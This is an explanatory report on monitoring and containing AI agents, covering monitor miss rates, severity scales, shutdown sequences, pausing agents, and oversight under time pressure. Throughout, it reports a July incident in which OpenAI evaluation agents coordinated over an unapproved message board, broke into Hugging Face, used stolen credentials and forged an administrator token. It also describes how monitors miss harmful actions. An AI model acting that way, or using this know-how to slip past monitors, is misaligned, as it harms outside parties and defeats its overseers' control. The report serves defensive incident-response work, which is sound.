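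Anthropic, another AI developer, has published measurements of a two-stage check in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention, so the company built software to decide which actions to block. According to Samsen Knowledge, the first stage makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flags. Both stages use the same model and see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot persuade them to approve an action.

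gu-log (2026) reproduces Anthropic's results:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage passed on about 89 per cent of the true alerts in the 52 real cases, close to the 90 per cent in the invented example. It also passed on about 5 per cent of the false alerts, five times the rate in the example. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. If the agents in the earlier example had the same error rates, they would still produce about 4,000 false alerts a day.

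A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. The wholesaler could have a language model read the reporting agent's trajectory and use a simple rule to count rows in the database's own log. Both checks could still fail, for instance if the agent's account was missing from both systems. If the rule only reviews what the model has flagged, it cannot catch anything the model missed. For the most serious actions, such as exporting customer records, either check should be able to raise an alert on its own.

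### Measurements from 2026

Few outsiders have measured how well agent monitors work in everyday use. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of Anthropic's auto mode check in 128 scenarios, which varied in risk and in how much an action could affect. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, judged the agent's 253 actions, and people verified its judgements. The check missed 115 of 142 harmful actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8 per cent).

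These results are far worse than Anthropic's, but the stress test used scenarios written to be difficult, while Anthropic used examples from real work. Some actions in the stress test also never reached the full check, which skips tools it considers safe and file changes within a project. For the 160 actions that qualified for the full check, the miss rate was still 70 per cent. A company can't assume that a published error rate will apply to its own agents, particularly if they do different work.

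A monitor's miss rate for single actions can also understate its chance of detecting a longer incident. If an agent takes 20 harmful actions and the monitor has an 81 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses all 20 is about 1.5 per cent (0.81²⁰ ≈ 0.015). That detection rate would be good enough for an intrusion that develops over many hours, but the monitor would still have an 81 per cent chance of missing a single call that deletes a database. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, and a monitor that misclassifies the first action will probably misclassify similar ones.

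OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents examined tens of millions of trajectories over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, according to company figures reported by IT Brief UK. The monitor raised no real alerts at the highest level. The moderate alerts amount to at most one in 10,000 trajectories, few enough for a large security team to review. It also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this comparison covers only problems that people had noticed. OpenAI did not give a false-alarm rate. Its technical report says the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal coding work and not on research workloads, where the July incident began.

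No outside organisation appears to have published a false-alarm rate for agent monitoring across a working company. An operator therefore needs to measure its own:

- **False alarms:** during a trial that only records alerts, have people review a random sample and note the cause of each false one.
- **Missed actions:** have a test agent carry out harmless imitations of harmful actions, such as exporting a dummy customer table, without telling the analysts when.

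Reviewing a sample of unflagged actions would reveal little, because in the example above only one in two million is harmful. Planted tests are much more efficient. If the monitor catches all 60 planted actions of one kind, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of actions of that kind. This does not apply to kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

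### Joining weak signals across agents

A signal too weak to justify waking someone can become serious when it appears in several agents. Monitoring software can look for three connections in particular.

**Shared credentials.** If the purchasing agent's key appears in the delivery agent's session, someone or something has copied it. This signal is useful only if agents normally have separate credentials. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service, so a rule that joined alerts by credential would have connected nearly all of them.

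When several agents go off task at the same time, it is worth investigating. Suppose an operator has 200 runs, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of a harmless odd action in any hour. The operator should expect about one odd action an hour, and five or more in an hour would occur by chance only about once every 11 days. An outage could also send many agents off task at once, but finding one is not enough reason to close the alert, because OpenAI found that its models were particularly likely to probe their surroundings when their expected tools did not work.

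**Unexpected contact between runs.** Two runs that should be unrelated might write to the same folder, contact the same unusual website or repeat the same unusual phrase. Any one of these could be a coincidence, but together they suggest that the runs share a channel nobody approved.

A laboratory with limited monitoring capacity could also give extra attention to runs that have been stuck for a long time. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were ones no model had ever solved, although these made up only 22 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks (198 of 898). Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

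Elastic lists further signs of an automated attacker, including repeating actions that have already succeeded and searching for terms connected with a test. It recommends using these signs as context for other alerts, because ordinary software also repeats actions. Elastic also sells a tool that uses language models to combine alerts into one account of an attack. It demonstrated the tool on a reconstruction of the Hugging Face intrusion made partly from mock data, so the demonstration does not show how well the tool would have performed during the real intrusion.

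Joining alerts must also raise their severity, which apparently did not happen at Hugging Face in July.

### A four-level severity scale

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a 0-to-10 severity scale for the harm an action causes. A 0 is a reversible action on local files, a 7 might be deleting rows from a working database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. Anthropic used it to grade past sessions, when it could see what each action had done. During an incident, the harm may not have happened yet, so responders also need to consider which limits the agent has crossed and whether other agents are involved.

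The wholesaler might use this scale:

| Level | Trigger | Response time | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | One odd or refused action, after which the agent returns to its task | Review by the end of the next working day | Agent's owner |
| 2. Moderate | The agent tries another way around a refusal, or reads far more data than usual | An analyst investigates within an hour, at any time of day | On-call analyst and agent's owner |
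| 3. High | The agent crosses a security boundary or uses a credential not meant for it, or agents use an unapproved shared channel | Page at once; pause within 30 minutes unless someone can rule out a real problem | On-call analyst and head of security |
| 4. Critical | Harm reaches an outside party, sensitive data leaves the company, or the agent continues after a stop | Page and start stopping the agent at once | Everyone at level 3, the operations manager and a company director |

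If an alert fits two levels, the higher one applies. The response times apply to human responders, and pre-authorised responses run immediately at any level.

Any analyst should be able to raise an alert's severity level, but to lower it from level 3 or 4, they should have to write down which record shows that the agent stayed within its limits. Knowing which task produced the activity is not enough to justify lowering the level, as OpenAI's response on 27 June showed.

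Three cases show how the wholesaler would use the scale:

1. The reporting agent asks to open the payroll folder. The server refuses, and the agent goes back to its chart. This is level 1. If it then looked for another account that could open the folder, the alert would rise to level 2, and to level 3 if it used one.
2. The same agent reads 80,000 customer rows at 02:10, which starts as level 2 because there might be a good reason. At 02:12 the network monitor reports a 40 MB upload to an unfamiliar website. The software joins the two alerts and raises them to level 4, since customer data has probably left the company. If it had treated them separately, an analyst might not have looked at the first until 03:10.
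3. The purchasing and delivery agents both start writing notes to a temporary folder that neither normally uses. Each alert would be level 1 alone. Together they are level 3, because the agents seem to be using an unapproved shared channel, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

A severity scale also has to match the number of people available to respond. If the wholesaler gets three level 3 pages a night and nearly all are false, the on-call analyst will soon stop taking them seriously. The company should fix the rule that causes most of the false pages rather than extend the response time for every alert.

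### OpenAI's planned triggers and its claim about July

OpenAI is developing its own severity-based triggers for models that act against their instructions. The triggers will include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and attempts that succeed in bypassing another organisation's security controls. The company plans to specify which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond at each severity level. These triggers would cover much of what agents did before they reached Hugging Face, including their use of the message board.

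The triggers will rely partly on OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning and tool actions. OpenAI is extending these monitors to training and evaluation, and eventually aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff then use the full 30 minutes they have before pausing, an agent could keep working for an hour after the monitor flagged it. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

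OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If OpenAI dates the breach from the first data leak, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come at least five hours before an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on 10 July. Responders who acted on the page could have prevented the intrusion.

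OpenAI made this estimate in retrospect, and there are good reasons for caution. The company says it improved its reviews of past behaviour with the benefit of hindsight, and an incident is much easier to find when you know what it looked like. The company has not identified the action that would have triggered the page or said how many false pages the same settings would have produced that week. A more convincing test would run the unchanged monitor on several months of other evaluations, including some with planted incidents, and have outsiders count the false pages and missed incidents.

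A page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, so the 30-minute rule may matter as much as the better monitor.

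## Containing one agent and containing many

Once responders believe an alert is real, they have to stop the harm, usually before they know its cause. Stopping the agent's program is seldom enough, because much of the work it starts runs on other systems. If several agents share notes or credentials, the one that triggered the alert may not be the only one doing damage.

### Six actions against one agent

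| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running | How to confirm that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Rapid repetition | The same harmful action, more slowly | Count the agent's actions in the receiving system's log |
| Remove a tool | One kind of action through the harness | Other tools with the same effect, and calls already sent | Send a harmless test call through the harness; it should fail |
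| Pause | New steps by the agent | Scripts it has started, queued jobs, valid keys | Look for new steps in the trajectory and new actions in other systems' logs |
| Revoke credentials | New requests to services that check those credentials | The agent itself, and any other credentials it holds | Try the old key from a test machine; the service should refuse it |
| Isolate the host | Traffic to and from one machine | Programs on that machine, and copies elsewhere | Try to connect in both directions |
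| Terminate | The agent's program | Tokens, queued jobs, scheduled restarts, scripts it started | Check the list of running programs, then check again after the next scheduled start |

Actions lower in the table are more disruptive, but a drastic action does not include the milder ones. For example, terminating the food wholesaler's invoice agent leaves its bank key valid, while an agent whose key has been revoked can still write misleading notes that the purchasing agent will read. Responders therefore usually need to combine two or three actions.

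The right combination depends on the agent's tools. The invoice agent can pay suppliers only through a payment tool in its harness, so removing that tool stops the payments. The reporting agent writes and runs its own scripts. If an analyst removes its upload tool, a script can still upload files, so the analyst has to block its network connection too.

### What outlives the agent's program

Suppose an analyst terminates the invoice agent at 02:12 on a Saturday. The bank cannot tell that the program has ended, and it accepts any request with a valid token. If the agent received a one-hour token at 02:05, anything that holds a copy can make payments until 03:05. Disabling the agent's account may not help, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been revoked. In that case, the analyst has to block the account at the bank. Many systems also issue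 a longer-lived refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens, so the analyst should revoke that one first.

The agent may also have handed work to other systems. If it has approved 20 payments totaling $100,000, and the accounting system sends one to the bank each minute, the money will still leave the company after the agent is shut down unless someone pauses the payment queue.

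The agent itself may also restart. A scheduler might start it every night, or the software that replaces crashed programs might launch a new copy. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents* recommends disabling the agent's entry in the policy engine, the software that decides what each agent may do, so that no automated system restarts it by accident. NHI Management Group, which offers training on the accounts and keys that software uses, advises first pausing the software that launches agents, then disabling the agent's identity and the tokens issued to it.

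The July incident shows why this advice matters. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found material for a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage. A signing key is the secret a service uses to create tokens, and the agents used it to issue themselves a new administrator token. Revoking tokens one at a time achieves little when an agent can make more. Responders have to replace the key, which also cancels every legitimate token it has signed. Searching for suspicious programs would not have revealed the danger, because the agents did not need to leave one running.

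Silence is weak evidence that an agent has stopped, unless it had been acting often. If it made a payment every minute, five minutes without one are convincing. But an agent that acts at random about once an hour has a 37 per cent chance of being silent for an hour while still active, and a 5 per cent chance of being silent for three. For agents that act rarely, it is better to test whether they still have access.

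Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls such a test a stand-down drill. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. The article recommends that organisations withhold all access until they are sure their agents will obey. But obedience is hard to establish, and the article acknowledges that an order is worth little if the agent can keep using its tools. Confirming that the agent has lost access is easier and more useful. The article also recommends that the drill cover agents working as a team, for reasons shown in the refund example below.

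### Pausing or terminating

Pausing an agent preserves its working memory, open files and place in the job. Terminating it discards the memory, and on a single-use machine may discard the disk too, so investigators could lose temporary credentials, unsaved results and commands that the harness never recorded.

Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* adds a disconnected state between normal operation and termination. Responders stop sending the agent work, save its state and leave its machines running offline. The playbook reserves termination for active data theft, financial loss or safety risks. But the size of the harm is a poor reason to terminate. If the invoice agent is losing money, revoking its bank key stops the loss, and the agent can stay paused until someone copies its memory.

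Whether the pause will hold matters more. An agent with administrator rights on its machine may be able to undo a pause enforced by software on that machine, so responders should terminate such an agent from outside, for example from the cloud provider's console. Securight goes further and calls mechanical shutdown the only reliable containment, but a pause enforced by the harness or the host doesn't depend on the model's consent either.

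Both actions can interrupt a transaction halfway. The invoice agent first marks an invoice as paid and then instructs the bank. If it stops between these steps, the books show a payment that the supplier never received. If the order were reversed, the same interruption would leave a paid invoice marked as unpaid, and the next run might pay it again. A unique reference for each payment allows the bank to reject the duplicate. A pause makes an interrupted transaction easier to sort out because a person can see which step comes next. The harness can also give a tool call that is already under way up to ten seconds to finish before it pauses the agent, but it should not wait if that call is the harmful one, such as a deletion.

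Pausing an agent can also cause problems. The agent may be holding a lock on a database table that prevents clerks from updating it, and its connections may time out, so it could resume in a confused state. A pause should therefore be brief and end in termination. A reasonable default is to pause the agent, revoke its credentials, cut its connection, copy its memory and disk, and terminate it within an hour or so.

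Responders should terminate an agent at once if a pause fails its check or if the agent controls the software that enforces the pause. They may also have to terminate most copies when there are too many to save. With 700 agents running, for example, they could keep ten for the investigators and terminate the other 690.

### A map of who can affect whom

When an incident involves several agents, responders need to know which agents can instruct, inform or restart others. They can draw this as a graph, with a point for each agent, store and scheduler, and an arrow wherever one can affect another. The graph should also show which agents share a credential. Saul tells teams to catalogue in advance the chains of trust between services and the delegation tokens that let one program act on another's behalf. The graph should show both as arrows.

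Suppose the wholesaler uses a team of four agents to handle customer refunds. A coordinator assigns complaints to workers A, B and C, who each issue one $80 refund a minute. All four agents share one credential for the payment system and one memory store, where they record what they learn.

| From | To | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Workers A, B and C | Instructs them, and starts a replacement if one disappears |
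| Workers A, B and C | Coordinator | Inform it of their results |
| Any of the four | The other three | Informs them through the memory store |

At 10:00 worker B misreads a complaint and writes in the store that every late order qualifies for a full refund. By 10:05 workers A and C have read the note and are following it. An alert about B reaches the analyst, who terminates B at 10:12. A minute later the coordinator starts a replacement, which reads the note and follows it too. Over the next half hour the team issues 89 wrong refunds instead of the 90 it would have issued with B still running, so terminating B saves $80 out of $7,200.

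Other single actions fail too. If the analyst stops the coordinator, the workers keep processing the complaints they already have. If the analyst freezes the memory store, the agents that have read the note still follow it. Revoking the credential stops the refunds, but the agents can still pass the note on and may look for another way to finish the job, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The analyst needs a sequence that covers all of these routes:

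1. **Freeze writes to the memory store.** This takes seconds and stops agents from copying the bad note into new ones. The agents can still read it, so the analyst should also hide the note once someone has identified it.
2. **Revoke the shared credential.** This stops refunds by all four agents and by any replacement. If money is leaving fast and the freeze is slow, the analyst should do this first.
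3. **Pause agents with the same model or instructions.** The coordinator comes first because it can restart the others. Agents outside the team that read the memory store belong on the list too.
4. **Check for survivors.** These include open sessions under the shared account, attempts to use the old credential, queued refunds, scheduled restarts and copies of the note in other files.

If the payment system rejects the credential from 10:13, the team issues about three more wrong refunds, which cost $240 instead of $7,120.

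Sharing a credential makes the second step simple, but NHI Management Group warns that a shared account hides which agent broke the rules, so responders have to suspect all of them. Separate credentials would let the analyst cut off one worker, and a group label on the four would still let one command revoke them all.

The fourth step can take longer than the other three together. Two days after OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, agents set up a new message board there in a different form. The company notes that these agents ran on a model that was trained while an earlier board was in use. The model may have learned the habit in training, in which case rebuilding the service would not have removed it. That is a good reason to pause agents by model as well as by machine.

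### How fast a bad instruction spreads

Suppose that each newly affected agent passes a bad instruction to two others five minutes later, and that each recipient does the same.

| Minutes | Newly affected agents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 15 | 8 | 15 |
| 20 | 16 | 31 |
| 25 | 32 | 63 |
| 30 | 64 | 127 |

A team that contains the spread after 15 minutes has 15 agents to deal with, and a team that takes 30 minutes has 127. Epidemiologists call the average number of new cases from each case the reproduction number, *R*, which is 2 here. After *n* rounds the total is (*R*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (*R* − 1), so the six rounds in 30 minutes give 2⁷ − 1 = 127.

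If *R* is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the spread dies out. If the spread starts from one agent, the expected total number of affected agents is then 1 / (1 − *R*), so an *R* of 0.8 leads to five on average and an *R* of 0.5 leads to two.

*R* is the number of agents that each affected agent reaches, multiplied by the chance that a recipient accepts the instruction and passes it on. An operator can reduce either factor. If each agent reaches two others, a check on incoming messages has to block more than half of the bad ones to bring *R* below 1. Responders can also pause affected agents, but they have to catch more than half before those agents pass the instruction on. Slowing the agents down doesn't change *R*, but it gives responders more time. If each round took ten minutes instead of five, 15 agents would be affected after half an hour.

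Even a good check may come too late. Suppose the operator turns on a filter after 30 minutes that cuts *R* from 2 to 0.8. The 64 newly affected agents still spread the problem to about 51 more, then 41, then 33 and so on, for a total of about 256 more. If the operator had turned on the same filter after ten minutes, when only four agents were newly affected, the total would have been about 16 more. Late in an outbreak, responders have to pause the affected agents as well as filter their messages.

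Shared stores can make *R* very large. If 40 agents read one memory store, a single bad note can reach the other 39 in one round, and a filter would have to stop more than 97 per cent of bad notes to bring *R* below one. Few filters are that good, so freezing the store is safer. In a company with 40 agents, the doubling also stops after about 25 minutes because there are no unaffected agents left.

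The July incident gives a rough idea of how readily agents take up what others write. About 58 per cent of the agents that found the message board (700 of 1,200) joined the attack. If agents accepted and passed on a bad instruction at that rate, it would keep spreading even if each agent reached only two others, because on average about 1.2 of them would accept it and pass it on (2 × 0.58 ≈ 1.2). But the figure comes from one incident, and nobody varied the links between agents to measure their effect. The agents that found the board were also unusually persistent, and joining an attack is not the same as passing on a message.

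An operator can measure *R* for its own agents with a harmless experiment. It sets up test copies of the agents, tells one to end every note with "heron", and counts how many others pick up the habit directly from that one. Each agent should take a turn as the starting point, because a coordinator reaches more agents than a worker does. If 24 agents pick up the habit directly across 30 runs, the best estimate of *R* is 0.8, but the true value could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.2. The operator would need more runs before relying on the spread to die out by itself. The result would also apply only to instructions that agents are about as likely to copy as this one.

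### Chains, loops and identical copies

The calculation assumes that agents pass the fault to one another. Responders should check this, because cutting links between agents won't contain the fault if every agent already has it.

In a **chain**, one agent's error passes to agents that are working properly. The wholesaler's forecasting agent might report cheese demand in kilograms when the purchasing agent expects ten-kilogram cases. The purchasing agent then orders ten times too much, and the delivery agent books ten times too many lorries. Responders should pause the forecasting agent and hold the orders and bookings based on its figures. The other two agents can resume work once they have correct numbers.

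In a **loop**, agents reinforce one another's actions, and there may be no single faulty agent. For example, a pricing agent cuts the price of yoghurt because stocks are high. The purchasing agent sees sales rise and orders more, stocks go up, and the pricing agent cuts the price again. Responders have to break the link in both directions, preferably by pausing both agents at once, as the exchange paused every trader in the Flash Crash. If they pause only the pricing agent, the purchasing agent will keep ordering based on sales at an absurdly low price.

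Identical copies of an agent can fail together without communicating. If 40 branches each run an agent on the same model, and an update makes the model confuse days and months, all 40 agents will misread delivery dates at about the same time. Responders need to find every agent on the new version and pause them together. Freezing the agents' shared notes won't help, because the error comes from the update.

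The order of events helps responders tell these failures apart. An error in a chain follows the arrows on the map, while in a loop the same agents take turns making larger and larger changes. Copies fail at nearly the same moment, even where no arrow connects them. Responders who can't tell which failure they have should use the four-step sequence, because it covers both the links and the copies. In July, responders needed to cover both because many agents ran on one model and also shared a message board.

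Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a related distinction for catastrophes in which people could regain control of AI systems only at extreme cost. For accidental losses of control, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic interventions prepared in advance that operators can reset quickly. They work because breaking the connection between the systems stops the trouble. An AI system that is deliberately resisting will adapt, so for those cases he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures. The framework is conceptual, and most company incidents are far smaller than those he has in mind, but the same reasoning applies to them.

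He classes unplanned coordination among agents as accidental. The July incident doesn't fit that category neatly. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test, but the agents rebuilt their access when Hugging Face closed a route. Responders can see whether the activity comes back by another route after they cut a link, even though they can't settle what an agent intends while it is spreading. If the activity does come back, they should stop cutting links one at a time and immediately disable the model and all of its credentials.

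### Key Practice 6 and stopping agents by type

The sixth Key Practice from NIST, NSA and CISA covers much of the same sequence. As The National Law Review describes it, operators should automatically shut down affected trajectories and pause similar agents. They should also revoke the credentials an agent has accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close the routes by which the agent could return, such as backdoors in code and hidden communication channels. Under this practice, OpenAI should replace all 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July, whether or not an agent used them, because reading a secret counts as accessing it.

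Pausing similar agents is less automatic. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agencies make this pause depend on the severity of the incident, and that it lasts while the operator strengthens its protections. The operator also has to decide which agents count as similar. Sensible criteria would include having the same model, instructions, credential or shared channel. The shared channel matters most for agents in a chain, while the model and instructions matter most for identical copies.

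Responders need a way to find agents of a given type before they can pause them. OpenAI is developing tools to identify and halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. Such tools might have found the last checkpoint sooner in July, but OpenAI has published no test of them, so their speed and coverage are unknown. The company also plans to decide who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and approve a restart when a model acts against its instructions.

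Their coverage will depend on labels. If a researcher starts a run without recording which model it uses, a search for that model will miss it. An agent that starts a program of its own, as some of OpenAI's did in July, is unlikely to label it correctly. The company could check the labels against a record that agents don't write, such as the list of machines that have loaded the model's weights. It should inspect any machine on that list that has no matching label.

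OpenAI's other measures in July made it harder for anyone to start the agents again. Besides blocking ExploitGym, it took the test off the list of available evaluations. It cut research workloads off from the package service that had carried the agents' messages, and later removed the service from that environment. It also moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the original copies and began changing the keys that protect the checkpoints. Nobody can launch another copy of the model without its weights, so restricting access to them gives more assurance than finding every running program.

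The wholesaler can build a modest form of this from its inventory by adding the version of each agent's instructions and making the entries searchable by software. An analyst could then use one command to pause every agent that reads the supplier notes. The command should first list the agents it will stop, since a label that is too broad could also halt unaffected agents, such as the payroll agent.

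### Containment inside the agent's own loop

All the actions so far come from outside the agent. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) instead has the agent detect and repair its own incidents. Operators write rules, each with a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in ordinary language, and a remedy that tells the agent what to do about it. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. It checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder and, if so, tells the agent to delete the copy and make sure no others remain.

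After each tool call, the agent checks the state of its environment against the relevant rules. If it finds an incident, it abandons the original task and carries out the remedy with its own tools. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, another did chores in a simulated home, and the third used a web browser. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response was reasonable. Adding up the results for each category of risk gives these totals:

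| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that could be reversed |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The first row's repair score leaves out the other 445 coding incidents, in which the researchers considered the harm irreversible. These included deleted files and sensitive files posted online. AIR checks for an incident only after the tool has acted, so it can't prevent the first harm. Checking and repairing together took about 17 seconds for the code agent, 31 for the household agent and 38 for the browser agent. This is much faster than a person could manage, but the PocketOS database would have been gone before the code agent finished checking and repairing.

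AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe household and browser tasks, which is encouraging but compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, so many of those tests may have given AIR little chance to raise a false alarm. AIR's checks made safe tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer.

The blocking rules also reduced repeat incidents. When the code agent worked through the same 100 tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to zero. This shows that AIR can stop an incident from recurring, but is weaker evidence that it can prevent new ones.

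One objection is that this puts the agent that has just failed in charge of the remedy. That seems to have done little harm in these tests, probably because the agents were not working against their operator. Many had followed a risky instruction, and they then followed the new instruction in the rule. Such cases aren't control incidents, because the agents were doing as they were told, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that has chosen to go around a restriction.

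In a harder case, self-repair could fail for several reasons. If the agent took a harmful step because it misread the situation, it may misread the check in the same way. Hidden text that led it to delete a folder could also lead it to conclude that the deletion was approved. An agent trying to finish its task has an incentive to report that nothing is wrong. The agent needs working credentials to clean up, but responders would want to revoke them. Some remedies also destroy evidence. In one example, the browser agent deletes the phishing email that deceived it, which investigators would want to read.

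Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons. They suggest that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person. This would help when the agent recognises its uncertainty, but an agent that is confident and wrong would not pass the case on. A better test of the objection would plant a false claim in the agent's surroundings that the harmful action was authorised, then compare the agent's own response with that of a separate responder. The study did not test a separate responder.

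AIR is still useful for small, reversible accidents. For example, a household robot that has poured coffee on a television can switch it off and wipe it. The harness should handle anything more serious by pausing the agent, and the check should use records the agent can't change. One of the study's comparisons supports written playbooks more generally, since agents, like people, seem to respond better when somebody has worked out the steps beforehand. When the researchers removed the remedy from the rules and left the agent to devise its own, the success rate fell from 92 to 81 per cent for the household agent and from 98 to 77 per cent for the browser agent.

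### When the agents belong to different companies

So far the wholesaler could in principle stop every agent involved. Now suppose its purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, which books lorries through a haulier's agent. An error by any of the three agents can spread to the other two, and each company can pause only its own agent. The wholesaler doesn't know what memory stores the supplier's agent uses, or whether something will restart it.

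The July incident was already like this. The agents belonged to OpenAI, but they passed through several organisations on their way into Hugging Face:

| Organisation | What it could stop |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents themselves, and their way out to the internet |
| Hugging Face | Access to its own systems and the use of its credentials |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | The web application that agents took over and used as a relay |
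| A file-hosting service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | The account where agents kept credentials and programs |

No organisation in the table could have completed the containment alone. If Hugging Face had blocked traffic from the relay, the agents could have looked for another relay. After OpenAI stopped the agents, the files they had stored at Organization 1 stayed public until OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove them. Hugging Face still had to replace the credentials in those files, because anyone who found them could have used them.

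An organisation should therefore plan first for what it can do without help. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks in a readiness check whether a company's plan covers a breach of the company's systems by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request. The plan should also list what the company will block until someone answers. The wholesaler can refuse messages from the supplier's agent, hold the agent's orders and revoke any credential it has issued to the supplier.

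Short-lived credentials make this much easier. TechRadar recommends them for every agent, and they are especially useful between companies because access ends unless the issuing company renews it. If a supplier's agent places one order a minute using a 15-minute token from the wholesaler, it can place at most 15 more orders after the wholesaler stops renewing the token. With a 24-hour token, it could place up to 1,440.

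Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, MeriTalk reports. For companies whose agents deal with each other regularly, a short agreement could cover:

- a contact at each company who can pause its agent at any hour
- a stop signal that goes to the other company's harness, with no need for its agent to interpret it
- a shared reference number on every transaction, so that each side can find and hold the same ones
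- a promise to check for other agents that received the same messages

The stop signal should halt only the traffic between the two companies. Otherwise a mistaken or malicious signal from a supplier could shut down the wholesaler's whole purchasing department. The signal also needs a signature that proves who sent it.

Even with such an agreement, the wholesaler can verify only that its own systems now reject requests from the supplier's agent, not that the agent has stopped. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original problem. This risk is especially high when the threat is on another company's machines. The wholesaler should keep the block in place until the supplier can explain what went wrong and what it has changed, and its buyers can order by telephone in the meantime.

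## Keeping human decisions meaningful under time pressure

Automatic responses still leave people with hard decisions, such as whether to cut off a service that customers are using. They may have ten minutes to decide, in the middle of the night, using evidence that a machine selected. In those conditions a person can easily approve an action without weighing whether it is right.

### Three forms of oversight

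People supervise agents in three main ways. They approve each action before it happens, they watch the agent and step in when necessary, or they set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. Software practitioners use all three, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely they supervise depends on risk, trust and time pressure, among other things. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent products, of which 15 prompt users for approval while the agent works and 14 let them write rules in advance.

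| Arrangement | What it can control | Where speed defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Any single action, because the agent has to wait | At 30 seconds a request, one person can check only 120 actions an hour |
| Watch and intervene | Harm that builds up slowly | If noticing and stopping take two minutes, quicker harm is already complete |
| Set limits, review later | Whatever the limits cover, as fast as software can apply them | Nobody finds the cases that the limits missed until the review |

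On the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents took about 320 actions an hour. Approving each one would have kept three people busy without a break. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person watching to step in, but a request for approval or a fixed limit could have prevented it.

A reviewer who approves actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from the sequence. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then uploads the file. Each step can look harmless on its own.

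Human oversight exists in name only when the outcome would be the same without the human. Examples include an approver who clears a request every three seconds, a watcher who cannot stop the agent, and a manager who signed a set of limits without reading them.

### Conditions for a real decision

Suppose the food wholesaler's invoice agent asks the on-call analyst at 03:10 to approve payment of 40 overdue invoices totalling $180,000, and the request expires in one minute. Checking the invoices at 20 seconds each would take more than 13 minutes, so the analyst needs either more time or fewer invoices to check.

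The analyst also needs evidence not written by the agent. If the agent has misread the due dates, its summary will repeat the mistake, so the request should show the order database and the bank's payment history beside the summary. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of AI summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or got facts wrong, whereas summaries that analysts and AI wrote together could save effort and read better.

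Even with good evidence, the analyst can refuse a payment request only if there is a workable alternative, such as clerks who can pay the urgent invoices in the morning, and if the analyst has the authority to refuse without first persuading the head of accounts payable. If the analyst is asleep and the request expires unpaid, a few suppliers wait until morning, but if the system treats silence as consent, the payments go out without human oversight.

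### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The procedure OpenAI adopted after the July incident addresses several of these conditions. Staff should hear of concerning activity within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging it. After a severe alert, they should pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, OpenAI was still building the software that would end an evaluation if nobody responded.

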